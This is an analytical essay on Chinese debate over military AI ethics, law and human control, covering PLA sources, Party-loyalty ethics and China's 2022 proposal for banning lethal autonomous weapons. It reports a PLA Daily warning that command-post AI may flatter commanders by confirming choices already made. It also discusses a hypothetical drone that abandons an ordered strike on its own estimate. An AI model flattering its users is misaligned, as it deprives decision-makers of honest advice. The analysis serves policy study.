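# Chinese debate on the ethics, law and risks of military AI

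## Who writes about military AI in China and how to read it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adding artificial intelligence to their weapons, command posts and supply lines. Chinese officers, defence engineers, lawyers and strategists write mostly about how to win with it. A smaller part of their work covers the risks: weapons that kill the wrong people, harm for which nobody is held responsible, machines that escape control, and unintended wars. Nearly all of this writing is in Chinese, much of it is cautiously worded, and some of the writers are much closer to those in power than others.

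The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party and not to the state alone. It takes orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Asia Society notes that a state commission of the same name also exists, though in practice the same people sit on both. The CMC had seven members from 2017. By August 2026 purges had cut it to two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

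Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for war in which AI and autonomous systems are decisive. PLA theorists place it after mechanized warfare, which relied on tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatized warfare, which relied on the networks that connect them. Beyond that, the term is loosely defined. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) analysed 52 articles from Chinese media and found that most authors never define it.

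### The law of war in brief

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits whom and what armed forces may attack in war, and how. Three of its rules matter most for AI weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing that endanger civilians least, warning civilians where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts change. China is a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that sets out all three rules.

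Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a block of flats. Under the principle of distinction, the commander may aim at the truck, because it is a military object, but not at the flats. Under proportionality, the commander must weigh the number of residents the strike would probably kill against the military value of destroying that much ammunition. The conclusion might be different if the truck carried tents. Under the rule of precautions, the commander must check that it really is an ammunition truck, consider using a smaller warhead or striking an hour later on the open road, and stop if a school bus pulls up. The decision is judged by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, not by how the strike turned out.

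### Sources in order of authority

How much weight a Chinese text deserves depends on whose name is on it and the form in which it appeared. A 2013 China Strategic Perspectives study by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller analyzed this for Beijing's crisis warnings. In *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, editorials and "commentator" articles carry the authority of the paper and, through it, of the Central Committee, while articles signed by individuals do not. The army's newspaper uses the same forms, but they rank at least one level lower in authority.

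Xi's own speeches and the CMC's regulations have the most authority, but outsiders seldom see a military regulation in full. Among the sources that appear regularly, statements by the Ministry of National Defense and the government's defence white papers rank highest. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports a typical statement by the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, who said on 11 March 2026 that people must keep all relevant weapon systems under human control. This is a public commitment by the ministry, but it is one sentence long, and Jiang made it in reply to a question about the American military's dealings with technology companies.

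White papers are longer but have the same drawback. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015) recommends them for basic terms and policies but warns against relying on them for information about capabilities. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* shows how vague an official phrase can be. The Party has promised "world-class forces" by mid-century, which might mean forces with the most modern weapons, forces able to beat the United States in a regional war, or forces able to operate worldwide.

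The next source is *PLA Daily*, which began publication in 1956 and which USC Libraries describes as the CMC's official newspaper. Foreign studies rely heavily on it, and it supplied 69 percent of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's articles. Analysts disagree somewhat about how much authority a signed article in it carries. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, credits military newspapers with implicit authority because the Party vets them and they circulate throughout the PLA. Lim adds that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authorisation. But Godwin and Miller's rule still applies, because an institution can allow a view to be published without adopting it. In March 2021 the paper ran a column in which one author expected unmanned systems to take over nearly all combat and another insisted that humans must keep control of the decision to fire. The CMC can hardly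 have endorsed both. A single signed article shows what the editors consider acceptable to print, but a position that the paper prints for years without retreating from it is much closer to the institution's own.

The books and journals of three PLA institutions rank below the newspaper: the Academy of Military Science, the army's top research institute, which reports to the CMC; the National Defense University, which educates senior officers; and the National University of Defense Technology, which trains scientists and engineers. Their collective works outrank their staff's individual articles. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy wrote *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments, whereas the two colonels who wrote the much more famous *Unrestricted Warfare* were giving their own views. The National Defense University also publishes a *Science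 of Military Strategy*, and the 2020 edition is the university's (Mayer 2025, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*).

Defence-industry engineers rank lower still. They publish in journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Command Information Systems and Technology*, often with PLA researchers. They have no authority to state PLA policy, but they know how a target-recognition system fails, and their evidence on whether a weapon works as intended may be better than a spokesman's.

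Civilian scholars of law and international relations have the least official authority and often write the most openly. They can set out a full legal argument, including objections, which ministry statements never do, but they usually lack knowledge of the PLA's weapons and orders. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is harder to classify because its working groups include both civilians and PLA academics. Its papers are not binding, but if PLA academics helped write a definition or a proposed limit, at least some people in uniform were free to discuss it with outsiders. It therefore deserves more weight than the same proposal from a law professor working alone.

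The PLA's own theorists may soon have less freedom to choose their subjects under new regulations on military theory work, which took effect on 1 March 2026. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang 2026) reconstructs the regulations from official announcements and *PLA Daily* articles, because the PLA has not released the full text. Management departments are to assign important research tasks, track each project from proposal to evaluation, and inspect the work along the way. *PLA Daily* lists researchers setting their own agendas among the faults to be corrected. The regulations also promise a channel for independently developed research, so such work may continue. But an article on AI risk published by a PLA institute after March 2026 is more likely than one from 2019 to have been assigned from above, so a foreign reader may learn more from it about the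 institution and less about the author.

### Why the writing is indirect

Metcalf gives two reasons why PLA authors write guardedly. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets and will not publish anything that might help an adversary, and recommending policy is the Party's prerogative. So a PLA researcher who fears that autonomous weapons will leave nobody accountable summarises Western scholars who are concerned, without saying that the PLA should be. In 2021, scientists at the National University of Defense Technology published an article of roughly this kind on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons. The PLA funded the research, and the article cited only foreign works.

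This reading is plausible but easy to take too far. Western philosophers and lawyers had built up a large literature on autonomous weapons by then, and a Chinese author entering the field would have had to cite it, whether or not they were worried. Foreign citations alone are therefore weak evidence of concern. The evidence is stronger when the author applies the point to Chinese forces, or when writers at unconnected institutions keep picking out the same worry. Although these writers are usually indirect, some PLA authors drop the foreign frame. In 2019, for example, specialists at the Academy of Military Science asked outright who would be accountable when an intelligentized weapon destroyed civilian targets by mistake.

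Chinese writers can also raise a subject indirectly by discussing American conduct. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, noticed a rise in PLA commentary on the wartime use of AI by the United States. Jang (2026), in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses the dangers of military AI through a dispute between the US government and an American company over military use of its language model. Such writing can be propaganda, a safe way to discuss a problem that any army would have, or both. It helps to look at what the author blames. Blaming American hegemony implies nothing about China, but if the author blames software that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, a Chinese officer reading the article will know that the PLA's software could make the same mistake.

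Some of the vagueness is strategic rather than a result of individual caution. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) map official, military and academic sources and identify strategic ambiguity as one of the defining principles of the Chinese discussion. It leaves room for international cooperation without giving up anything that national security might need. An unclear phrase in a government paper may therefore be deliberate, in which case close reading won't recover a precise meaning.

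Metcalf found in 2022 that China had produced a lot of research on military AI ethics but no public, official PLA policy on the subject. None seems to have appeared since, though the PLA may have an internal code. The government issued trial rules on AI ethics reviews in April 2026. The draft, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, addresses technology companies, universities and other organisations that build AI systems, and is not a military code.

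### Authorised positions and silences

Lim treats *PLA Daily* articles as evidence of which positions the PLA has authorised, repeated and declined to revise, but not of what officers privately believe. The same applies, more weakly, to the PLA's other publications. None of them discloses classified rules, so an order on when a drone crew may fire, or an internal procedure for checking whether a new weapon is lawful, could be stricter or looser than anything in print.

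Publications are also a poor guide to practice. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025. They found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics and training, but only concepts for using it to speed up battlefield decisions, with no evidence of a concrete application.

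Missing topics are harder to interpret. The same study found little attention to uncontrolled AI, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and says it cannot tell why. PLA researchers may not care about these risks, may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may regard them as a matter for civilian specialists. The choice of sources probably explains part of the gap. The 16 journals in the review are overwhelmingly technical (*Acta Automatica Sinica*, *Control Theory and Applications*), and a philosopher or lawyer would be unlikely to send an article there. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, reading mostly newspaper articles from 2017 to 2020, did find writers who argued that cheap robots would make war more likely. The Academy of Military Science specialists of 2019 listed a superintelligence that enslaves humanity among their concerns. The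 RAND finding is therefore good evidence about what engineers in those journals were working on over 19 months, but rather weak evidence about what the PLA as a whole has considered.

A topic's absence from Chinese military writing is more revealing when writers often discuss closely related topics. Lim searched roughly 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword. The newspaper's writers often discuss flawed training data for AI and officers who file false reports. Lim found no article in which they connected the two by asking whether officers frightened by the purges might falsify the reports on which military AI will depend. Writers may not have seen the connection, but it seems more likely that they cannot print it, since Xi ordered the purges. Open sources cannot settle which explanation is correct. Lim argues that, either way, the PLA cannot work on the problem in its own press.

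### Translation and selection

Jiang Bin's statement of March 2026 reached English readers in two versions. Xinhua reported that he demanded "human primacy" and warned of "technological runaway". *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, reports that he called for military AI to be "human-led" and warned of "loss of control". Someone who read the two separately might think they described different policies. "Runaway" and "loss of control" are presumably translations of the same Chinese word, 失控 (*shikong*), which can describe anything from a drone that loses its radio link to an AI system that nobody can shut down.

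Other terms mislead because the usual English word is narrower or broader than the Chinese. An "intelligent weapon" (智能武器) has some AI-based ability to recognise, track, decide or attack. An autonomous weapon, in the ordinary English sense, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Many intelligent weapons are therefore not autonomous, and a translator who swaps the terms can make a remark about missile guidance look like one about autonomous weapons. *Weishe* (威慑), usually translated as "deterrence", also covers pressure to make an opponent do something. "Intelligent warfare" and "intelligentized warfare" are translations of the same Chinese term, while "military intelligentization" (军事智能化) is broader and covers any military use of AI, including in warehouses.

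Readers who rely on English see only a selection of Chinese texts, and the PLA supplies very little of it. Exovera's *PLA Service and Theater Command Articles Published in January 2025* (2025) counted 71 official online articles about the services and regional commands that month, two of them in English. Foreign governments and research institutes choose most of the rest, and they choose what bears on their own worries, such as new weapons and plans for beating the United States. CSET observed in 2024 that foreign assessments of Chinese military AI often leave out what Chinese experts think of their own progress, or lack of it, and drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles to fill the gap. Someone looking for partners in arms control may have the opposite bias, translating cautious authors and coming away thinking them typical.

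Repetition makes these problems worse. Erickson's *Studying a Closing China* describes Beijing tightening its controls on information. With fewer original sources to consult, analysts quote one another. Fravel (2012) traced a claim about Chinese missile brigades in Tibet from a Georgetown University study back to an essay supposedly published in the *Times of India*. He could not find the essay on the newspaper's website or in a news database, so the claim's origin remained unknown.

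## Military ethics in a Party army

In PLA writing, "military ethics" mostly means the character of the soldier. The character PLA writers want is political, beginning with loyalty to the Communist Party, and they value it because they think it makes an army fight better. They also discuss when killing in war is justified, which English-speaking readers will probably expect to be the main topic, but it is a smaller part of the subject.

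Wang Lianbin's 2002 *PLA Daily* article *忠于党是军人道德修养的灵魂* ("Loyalty to the Party is the soul of soldiers' moral cultivation") gave a Marxist argument for putting loyalty first. Wang, who taught at a PLA political college, argued that every army exists to carry out political tasks and belongs to a class, and that parties usually lead classes. An army that calls itself national therefore serves whichever party or parties lead the ruling class. In his view, Western armies look neutral only because several bourgeois parties lead the class they serve. He argued that Chinese soldiers owe the Chinese Communist Party unconditional loyalty because it represents the working class and the whole people. Deng Xiaoping had told the army to be loyal to the Party, the people, the state and socialism. Wang held that these four loyalties are consistent, with loyalty to the Party at the core.

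The argument depends on the Party and the people having the same interests. If those interests conflicted, Wang's soldier would have no guidance except to side with the Party.

Wang was one professor writing more than twenty years ago, but the PLA's rules reflect much the same view. The Central Military Commission (CMC)'s *中国人民解放军内务条令（试行）* (2018), a trial version of the internal service regulations that has since been revised, requires units to make their members "absolutely loyal, absolutely pure and absolutely reliable". The soldier's oath puts obedience to the Party's leadership first, followed by service to the people and obedience to orders. Another article makes fighting power the only fundamental standard for the PLA's work. PLA Daily's *中央军委印发《关于构建新时代人民军队思想政治教育体系的意见》* (2021) summarises a CMC opinion on political education that likewise instructs educators to produce successors who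 obey the Party and to help the army win.

Political officers are in charge of teaching this. According to *一部军队思想道德教育的好教材*, Luo Guojie's review of a textbook on soldiers' morals, the propaganda office of the PLA's General Political Department organised the writing of the book, and Wang was one of its authors.

Metcalf found that PLA authors rarely discuss ethics for its own sake. They hold up selfless soldiers as models and complain about recruits who care too much for money, individuality and their phones. This helps to explain why the Academy of Military Science specialists included leaks of personnel data through commercial AI systems in their 2019 list of the ethical problems of military AI. If ethics is there to serve fighting power, a leak that shows an enemy where the army is weak is an ethical problem, though a Western ethicist would probably call it a security problem.

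The concept can also include other questions. F. Tang, whose 2016 book on military ethics culture Metcalf quotes, lists high-tech weapons development and the law of war among the matters that PLA ethics has to settle.

### Just war theory and professional codes

Just war theory is a tradition in philosophy and theology about when it is right to go to war and what is permissible while fighting. Its standards apply to both sides, and to the government giving the orders as much as to the soldier. Anyone can use them without belonging to a particular army or approving of its cause.

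A professional code is narrower, because it covers only the conduct of one occupation. The US Army has written its code into doctrine, and *Doctrine defines Army ethic in new chapter* (Ackerly, 2015) describes the nearly two years of collaboration behind that revision. *「軍事倫理教育」研究* (Kuo Huang-nan, 2018) compares American, PLA and Taiwanese ethics education and identifies the sources of the American code. The legal sources include the Constitution, treaties and the law of war, and the moral sources include the just war tradition and universal human rights.

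Kuo concludes that PLA ethics has the form of a professional code but is a tool of Party policy. His conclusion deserves some caution because he is a political officer at the National Defense University of Taiwan, the PLA's most likely opponent, and he presents Taiwan's own code as a form of soft power. His account also includes evidence against his conclusion. Mao's rules forbade soldiers to take even a needle from ordinary people, molest women or mistreat prisoners. Hu Jintao's 2008 list of core values for soldiers put love of the people second, after loyalty to the Party. An army that enforced these rules would behave well in many of the situations that concern just war theorists.

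The larger difference is the source of the rules' authority. American officers swear to support the Constitution and can, at least in principle, appeal to it against a superior. Wang's scheme places nothing comparable above the Party.

### Sovereignty, Party control and ambiguity

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find deliberate ambiguity in the Chinese discussion of military AI, along with two principles. Chinese actors base ethics on sovereignty rather than universal norms, and they want the Party to lead human control of military AI. The two scholars describe an active debate, conducted on China's own political terms, about how to govern military AI, and they don't think China rejects ethics.

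In its 2021 position paper on military AI, which Metcalf quotes, the Chinese foreign ministry asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use weapons. This is an example of basing ethics on sovereignty, because it would let each state judge its own weapons by its own ethics. But in the same passage the ministry appeals to the common values of humanity and asks states to comply with international humanitarian law. So the sovereignty principle applies to ethics much more than to law, and even on ethics the official language is mixed.

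Sovereignty also appears as something that AI can violate. In Jiang Bin's March 2026 statement for the defence ministry, as China Daily (2026) reported it, using AI to violate other nations' sovereignty is on the same list of ethical failures as giving algorithms the power of life and death. International humanitarian law keeps these apart, since it applies equally to the invader and the invaded. On Jiang's list a weapon could be under perfect human control and still be unethical because of whose territory it struck. (Just war theory also asks whether a war has a just cause, so this is hardly an exotic view.)

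Under Party-led control, people must control weapons, and those people must answer to the Party. Chinese usage of "human control" has other complications, but only this political condition matters for Metcalf's argument below.

*Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, offers a limited test of ambiguity in China's statements on autonomous weapons. It codes 31 documents line by line, 15 from international settings and 16 from domestic ones, and concludes that China intentionally hedges by tailoring what it says to the audience. The coding can show that the two sets differ, but it is much weaker evidence of intention, because diplomats write about treaties and officers write about battles, so their texts would differ even without coordination.

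### Does autonomy threaten the Party's control?

Metcalf argues that autonomous weapons give the PLA an ethical problem that other armies don't have. He compares it to squaring the circle. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The Party requires absolute control over the PLA.
2. In the PLA's conception of ethics, soldiers behave well by following the Party's guidance, so a loss of Party control is a moral failure and not only a military one.
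3. At some point the operator of an autonomous weapon hands control to the machine, which then acts without a person.
4. Autonomy therefore takes some use of force out of the Party's control, and is an ethical problem for the PLA even if the weapon hits only lawful targets.

Metcalf expects the PLA to field such weapons once it believes it has solved the control problem, whatever Chinese officials say in public.

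Premise 1 is secure. On the Party's centenary, for example, PLA Daily (2021) called the Party's absolute leadership the soul of a strong army. Premise 2 fits the regulations and Wang's article. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion is flawed, because "control" changes meaning between them.

The Party's absolute leadership is about whom the army obeys, which is a separate question from whether an operator can still steer or stop a particular weapon. Wang was arguing against people who wanted the army to belong to the state or to stay out of politics. A crew may have no control over a homing torpedo after launch, but the Party still controls the navy. Nor does the PLA expect its people to wait for instructions in every situation. Under Article 38 of the 2018 regulations, subordinates whose orders have become impossible to carry out, and who cannot reach a superior in time, must act on their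 own initiative in line with the commander's overall intent and report afterwards. If Party control is compatible with this kind of initiative, it could presumably be compatible with autonomous drones too.

Metcalf could fairly reply that the lieutenant, unlike the drone, has sworn an oath, had years of political education and can go to prison. But that changes the question to whether the machine will reliably do what its commander intends, which every army worries about.

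Autonomy might even appeal to the Party for political reasons, since a machine has no loyalty to a disgraced general. Lim discusses a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who suggest that China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a weak officer corps. They were writing about systems that advise commanders, not weapons that fire by themselves. Still, if they are right, the Party's wish for control gives it a reason to adopt AI as well as a reason to avoid it.

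Metcalf's thesis is hardest to reconcile with his own finding that none of the PLA texts on AI ethics he examined discussed the Party. The following arguments could all have come from a NATO officer. Hong, the *PLA Daily* columnist who insisted that humans keep the right to fire, cited the law of war and the civilians killed by American drones. Wu and Qiao, writing in the same newspaper in 2020, worried that long service on a virtual battlefield would distort soldiers' values and that the weaker side might resort to terrorism. Zhang and Yang, scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, preferred to combine humans and machines because they considered human judgment safer and more stable.

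Metcalf may be right to suggest that the Party's role goes without saying, but PLA authors writing on other subjects constantly mention the Party's leadership, however obvious it is. Lim's much larger count from *PLA Daily* articles published from 2018 to 2026 points the same way, with operational arguments for human command outnumbering arguments from Party control by well over 20 to one. The usual reason given for human command is that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war.

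Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. Professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA, so an operational argument can serve a political purpose. That purpose need not favour the Party's leaders. Lim points out that defending the commander's authority also protects professional officers from encroachment by algorithms or political actors.

The Marxist strand in the texts concerns people and weapons more than the Party. Mao argued in 1938 that people, not things, decide wars. Hong calls people the active factor that brings out a weapon's advantages, and a 2018 *PLA Daily* article in Lim's collection calls the human being the leading factor in war. This is a claim about how to win, and someone with no interest in the Party could accept it. Youngjune Chung, who also starts from Chinese Marxism, is more hopeful about the Party's role and argues that Party-led routines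 teach the armed forces self-restraint and respect for rules. Confucian ideas are harder to find. PLA ethics training draws on traditional norms such as selflessness and putting the group first, but none of the arguments about AI that Metcalf reports appeals to Confucius.

A modest version of Metcalf's thesis holds up: the Party won't accept a weapon it cannot rely on, and PLA political officers would treat that as a moral matter. There is little evidence that PLA authors oppose full autonomy *because* it threatens the Party.

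### When the order and the law conflict

Suppose a commander orders a drone, which can choose and attack targets by itself, to destroy a radar vehicle in a town. The drone finds the vehicle parked outside a clinic as staff carry patients in. Its software estimates that the civilian harm would be excessive, so the drone turns back. Suppose instead that the commander knows about the patients and tells the drone to strike anyway, and it does.

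International humanitarian law supports turning back if the estimate was sound. It condemns the strike on the clinic and does not excuse the commander who ordered it. Most just war theorists would agree with both judgments. An American professional code leads to much the same conclusions, since American soldiers only have to obey lawful orders. An American commander might still be alarmed by a drone that abandons missions on its own assessment, particularly if it had mistaken a warehouse for a clinic.

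Under Article 38, however, subordinates who think an order doesn't fit the facts may propose a change, but must carry out the order unless the commander changes it. The article contains no exception for unlawful orders, although the same regulations commit the PLA to acting according to law. The drone that turned back could still have destroyed the radar vehicle, so by this standard it disobeyed. Under an ethic that begins with obedience, it would be at fault for that even though the patients survived.

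The commander could avoid the conflict by setting a limit on civilian harm before launch, so that turning back would comply with orders. Party control and humanitarian law require the same behaviour as long as superiors want the law obeyed and say so in advance.

Under an ethic of loyalty, the drone that struck the clinic did nothing wrong, because it followed orders. The commander can be condemned for betraying the army's duty to the people or the Party's own policy. But if the order came from the Party's top leaders, Wang's argument offers no ground for condemning it, because he regards the Party as the faithful representative of the people's interests. Humanitarian law and just war theory would condemn the order whoever gave it.

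Replacing the subordinate with a machine also removes the chance to object, which even Article 38 allows. A human pilot might ask the commander to confirm the order, or mention patients the commander hadn't known about. In June 2026, the South China Morning Post reported, a *PLA Daily* writer warned that AI systems in command posts may flatter their users by confirming choices already made and ignoring the alternatives. The writer was concerned about bad decisions, not unlawful ones, but such a system might also fail to alert a commander to the clinic.

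## What "human control" means in Chinese usage

Chinese officials, officers and scholars mostly agree that people should control military AI. They use several terms for this control, and a weapon could meet the requirements of one but not another.

The most concrete expressions describe what a person does during a single attack. With a human in the loop (人在回路中), the weapon finds a target and waits for a person to approve the strike. With a human on the loop (人在回路上), the weapon attacks unless the person supervising it steps in. With a human out of the loop (人在回路外), nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it. Chinese writers often shorten "in the loop" to 人在回路, which can cause confusion because it drops the character that distinguishes "in" from "on".

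Suppose twenty missiles are flying towards a ship. If its gun needs a human in the loop, an officer has to give twenty approvals in perhaps a minute. With a human on the loop, the officer switches the gun on, watches the screen and switches it off if an airliner appears. Lim found all three expressions in *PLA Daily*, whose writers describe commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the authority to intervene. That is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop.

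Controllability (可控性) covers much more than the moment of attack. In 2024 a working group at CISS, the Tsinghua centre, published a glossary of military AI terms, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* ("Interim results of research on AI terminology"), which gives "human control" as another name for controllability. The glossary calls for human judgment in the development, deployment and use of an AI system, so that people can guide, supervise, assess, interrupt or end what it does. It also calls for a system of accountability in which a human is ultimately responsible. A naval gun that needs approval for every shot could fail this standard if nobody had checked its software before installing it. The standard might still allow a gun that picks its own targets, provided that the navy had tested it, limited where it could fire, kept a working off switch and made someone answerable for it. The concept comes from general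 AI governance, and the entry cites two foreign ministry position papers and a guide to AI ethics standards, but no military manual.

Human primacy (由人主导, literally "led by people") is the vaguest of the expressions, because it puts people in charge without specifying what they have to do. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes an expectation in the PLA that "human-machine collaborative decision making" will become the norm, with AI and officers complementing each other in command. People could be said to lead such an arrangement if they set the aims, even if the machine made most of the decisions. An article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that human supervision might weaken greatly, or disappear, as AI spread from tactics to strategic decisions, but the term "human primacy" provides no standard for judging when that has happened.

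### A scholars' phrase

The usual phrase in international debate is "meaningful human control". It means that people have enough knowledge, judgment and power to intervene that someone can be held answerable for an attack. How much is enough is contested. The CISS drafters state that the phrase is not an official military term and that scholars proposed it in their papers. They understand it to mean that a person gives the final confirmation at key points, which amounts to having a human in the loop. These points include verifying the target, locking on to it and preparing to strike. The aim is to keep the decision from resting entirely on sensors or the weapon.

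Even the Chinese wording is unsettled. The drafters write 有目的的人类控制, which is closer to "purposeful human control". A 2023 report for the same centre by Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi, *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* ("The alliance politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), uses 有意义的人类控制, a more literal translation of "meaningful human control".

The glossary came from an unofficial dialogue that CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, have run since 2019. Each side wrote its own definitions to show the other what it meant by each term. Four of the 14 members of the Chinese working group hold or have held posts at PLA universities.

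In the American companion glossary, Brookings (2024), meaningful human control means that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that they act lawfully, and have effective control over the weapon through proper design, testing and training.

The Chinese definition is stricter than the American one about when a person must act, but less strict about what that person must know. An operator might tap "confirm" every four seconds on a screen that shows only a box around a vehicle. She meets the Chinese definition but fails the American one, because she cannot know whether the strikes are lawful. Another operator might launch a well-tested anti-radar drone over desert where she has good reason to think the only thing present is an enemy air-defence battery, and let the drone choose which radar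 to hit. She arguably meets the American definition, but she fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

Neither definition is government policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Zhu and colleagues note that the United States long preferred "judgment" to "control" at the UN and took "appropriate" to mean that no fixed standard suits every situation. They think the vagueness of "human control" has been useful at the UN because it lets states explain very different positions in the same words. Elsa Kania wrote in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that she knew of no PLA counterpart to the directive.

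So it is risky to attribute the phrase "meaningful human control" to China. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes China's position at the UN as a demand for meaningful human control, but China's main paper on the subject, from 2022, refers only to "human control". Even if a Chinese diplomat agreed to the longer phrase, the PLA might not have a definition of it to apply.

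### From identification to reset

The CISS glossary also sets out a six-entry decision chain (决策链) for AI systems. One such system might be a drone looking for self-propelled guns near a village.

1. **Target identification** (目标识别). The AI system uses sensor data to work out what surroundings the object is in, what type of object it is and which side it belongs to. The drone classes a tracked vehicle in an orchard as an enemy gun.
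2. **Target confirmation** (目标确认). The AI system verifies the identification, and checks against the law of war and the rules of engagement that the target is a lawful one.
3. **Action authorisation** (行动授权). The AI system receives permission for particular actions, with explicit rules and limits, and may then decide and act within them under human supervision. The drone may attack guns inside a marked area until noon.
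4. **Decision confirmation** (决策确认). After the AI system has made its decision, a further review covers whether the decision is lawful, reasonable and feasible, and what the risks are.
5. **Task termination** (任务终止). The task stops, perhaps because the drone has completed it, lacks the resources to go on or has met an insuperable obstacle, or because the task has lost its purpose.
6. **Task reset** (任务重置). The task goes back to its starting state, or gets new conditions, aims, steps and resources.

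"Authorisation" here means permission for a range of actions within which the drone may choose, though English-speaking readers may take it to mean approval of the strike on the vehicle in the orchard. Approval of that strike, if there is one, has to come under decision confirmation. The drafters don't say who carries out the confirmation, mentioning only "processes and mechanisms". If a person does it, the chain keeps a human in the loop and agrees with the drafters' own reading of meaningful human control. If a second program does it, the only human involvement left may be the general supervision promised under authorisation.

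The entry on target confirmation is also hard to reconcile with that reading. It has the AI system decide whether the target is lawful, though verifying the target is one of the points at which the drafters wanted a person to make the final decision. They may have meant the machine to check first and the person to check again, but they don't say so. Their examples of termination also omit the case that matters most to the law of war, in which an operator sees that the "gun" is a harvester and calls off the attack. However, the examples aren't meant to be exhaustive, and the entry on controllability does give people the power to stop a system.

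The American experts used the same six-part heading but listed four terms from American targeting practice under it: target development, target acquisition, positive identification and target validation. Positive identification roughly matches the Chinese target identification. Validation matches much of target confirmation, since it covers the law of war and the rules of engagement, but it also involves checking whether hitting the target still serves the commander's objectives. The other four Chinese entries have no counterpart under the heading. The closest match for termination is elsewhere in the Brookings glossary, under "AI governability", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

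"Controllability" also means different things to the Chinese and the Americans. Americans define it as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making process and output. This definition omits the Chinese requirement that a human be ultimately responsible. Chinese and American delegations could therefore both endorse "controllable" weapons, and the Chinese might believe they had settled who answers for mistakes while the Americans thought the subject hadn't come up.

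### The five traits of an unacceptable weapon

China has been more specific about which weapons it would ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) went to the UN expert group that discusses such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. It proposes two categories, "unacceptable" weapons, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable autonomous weapon has five basic traits:

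- **Lethality:** its payload and means are sufficient to kill.
- **Autonomy:** there is no human intervention or control during the entire task. The Chinese term is 全自主性, "full autonomy", which makes the narrowness clearer.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody has any way to stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
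- **Evolution:** it learns on its own from its surroundings and extends its functions and abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is always under human control. People can use it in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable" way and suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. "Manageable" translates 可控, the adjective from which Chinese writers form "controllability", so an English reader could easily miss the link between "manageable" and "controllability".

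The proposed ban covers weapons with "all of the five characteristics", though the paper says its list is "not limited to" these five. In the CISS glossary's Chinese summary, an unacceptable weapon "should satisfy" (应满足) the five and possibly others. On that reading, adding characteristics would narrow the ban rather than widen it, because a weapon would have to meet every one.

Two imaginary weapons show how much this matters. One is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It looks only for enemy radar signals, its software doesn't change in flight, and its operator can call it off. The other is a swarm of drones that also has an abort command, but it learns during combat and has learned to attack anything that moves, which its designers didn't expect.

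| Trait | Loitering munition | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | Doubtful, since the operator can step in | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Impossible to terminate | No | No |
| Indiscriminate | No | Yes |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | Yes |
| Banned? | No | No |

As expected, the munition falls outside the category of weapons that China proposes to prohibit. The swarm does too, however many civilians it would kill, solely because it has an abort command. It still plainly fails the test for acceptable weapons, and using it would be unlawful because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

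Many real weapons would fall between the categories in the same way. If the loitering munition had no radio link, nobody could recall it after launch. It still wouldn't be unacceptable, since it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns, but it wouldn't be acceptable either, because people couldn't suspend it at any time. China's paper contains no rule for such a weapon, and it doesn't specify whether an abort command still counts when the enemy is jamming the radio. The paper encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution but not for termination, which may decide most cases in practice.

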